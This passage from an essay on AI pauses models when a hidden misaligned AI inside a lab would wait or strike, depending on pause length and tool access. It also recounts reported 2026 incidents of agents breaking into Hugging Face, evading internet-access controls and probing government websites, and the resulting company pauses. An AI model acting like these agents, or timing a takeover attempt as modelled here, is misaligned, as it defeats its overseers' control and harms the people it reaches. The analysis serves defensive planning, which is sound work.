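Defenders here gain much more by pausing against an AI inside the laboratory than they lose by pausing against one outside, so they should pause if they think the two are equally likely, unless the outside AI is already close to winning. Pausing would look worse if they did no security work in that time, because they would gain nothing while the outside AI grew eightfold.

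A pause may also lead a hidden AI to strike sooner, because the AI was waiting for better odds and may no longer expect them. Suppose an AI in the laboratory has been hidden for ten months, its chance of success is 10%, and *h* is 0.05. If progress continues, its best plan is to wait another ten months before striking, which is worth 12.1% to it now. If the developers announce a permanent pause, its chance will never exceed 10%, so its best plan is to strike immediately.

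The AI would wait out a short pause. Waiting *m* months for progress to resume reduces the value of its plan to 12.1% × e^(−0.05·m), which is still more than 10% if *m* is below about four. A longer pause would provoke an attempt, though a weaker one than the defenders would otherwise have faced. The defenders can reduce the danger further by restricting the AI's access to tools and networks before they announce anything, so that its chance of success falls before it learns that waiting is pointless.

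### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. That month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted hacking tests that involved outside systems and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

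OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on the 20th an agent in training had evaded the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

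By the reasoning above, the September pause was better designed to deal with a hidden AI than a halt to training alone would have been, because a model without tools has few ways to act on a decision to strike. But the company also could not use its strongest models for defensive work that needs tools, such as searching for software flaws. The August pauses were short enough that a patient AI would probably have waited for them to end, so any benefit had to come from what the companies repaired during them.

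These were decisions by single companies, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a broader approach in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

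The evaluators could help with the problem Fearon described. A company can't easily trust a rival's promise to slow down, but it might trust an outsider who can see what the rival is training. The other two steps depend more on that trust. In February, Anthropic had itself dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

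Opponents of a slowdown doubt that it is needed or that everyone would take part. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that companies can manage without an industry-wide slowdown, and ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Another argument against a slowdown is that the most careful developers are the most likely to pause, which could leave the lead to less careful ones. Defenders would then no longer have the strongest models first, even though the pause wouldn't make other developers any faster.

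The case for individual delays is reasonable when only one company has the dangerous model. It is weaker when several companies have similar models, because each would have to notice the problem in time and accept what it would lose by stopping.

Ord argued in the 2025 80,000 Hours interview for a moratorium on AI beyond human level, modelled on the ones scientists adopted for human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. He gave it only a 5–10% chance of working but thought that was high enough to justify trying. He also denied that the United States and China are trapped in a race, because if advanced AI is as dangerous as many experts believe, neither country gains by building it first, so neither has a reason to break an agreement.

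That depends on how each government judges the danger. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, shared restraint at 0.6 and a disaster at 0. It would break the agreement unless it put the chance of disaster above 40%. If it valued a disaster at −10 instead, a chance of about 4% would be enough for it to keep the agreement. Two governments could therefore accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether to stop, and each would need some way to check that the other had stopped.
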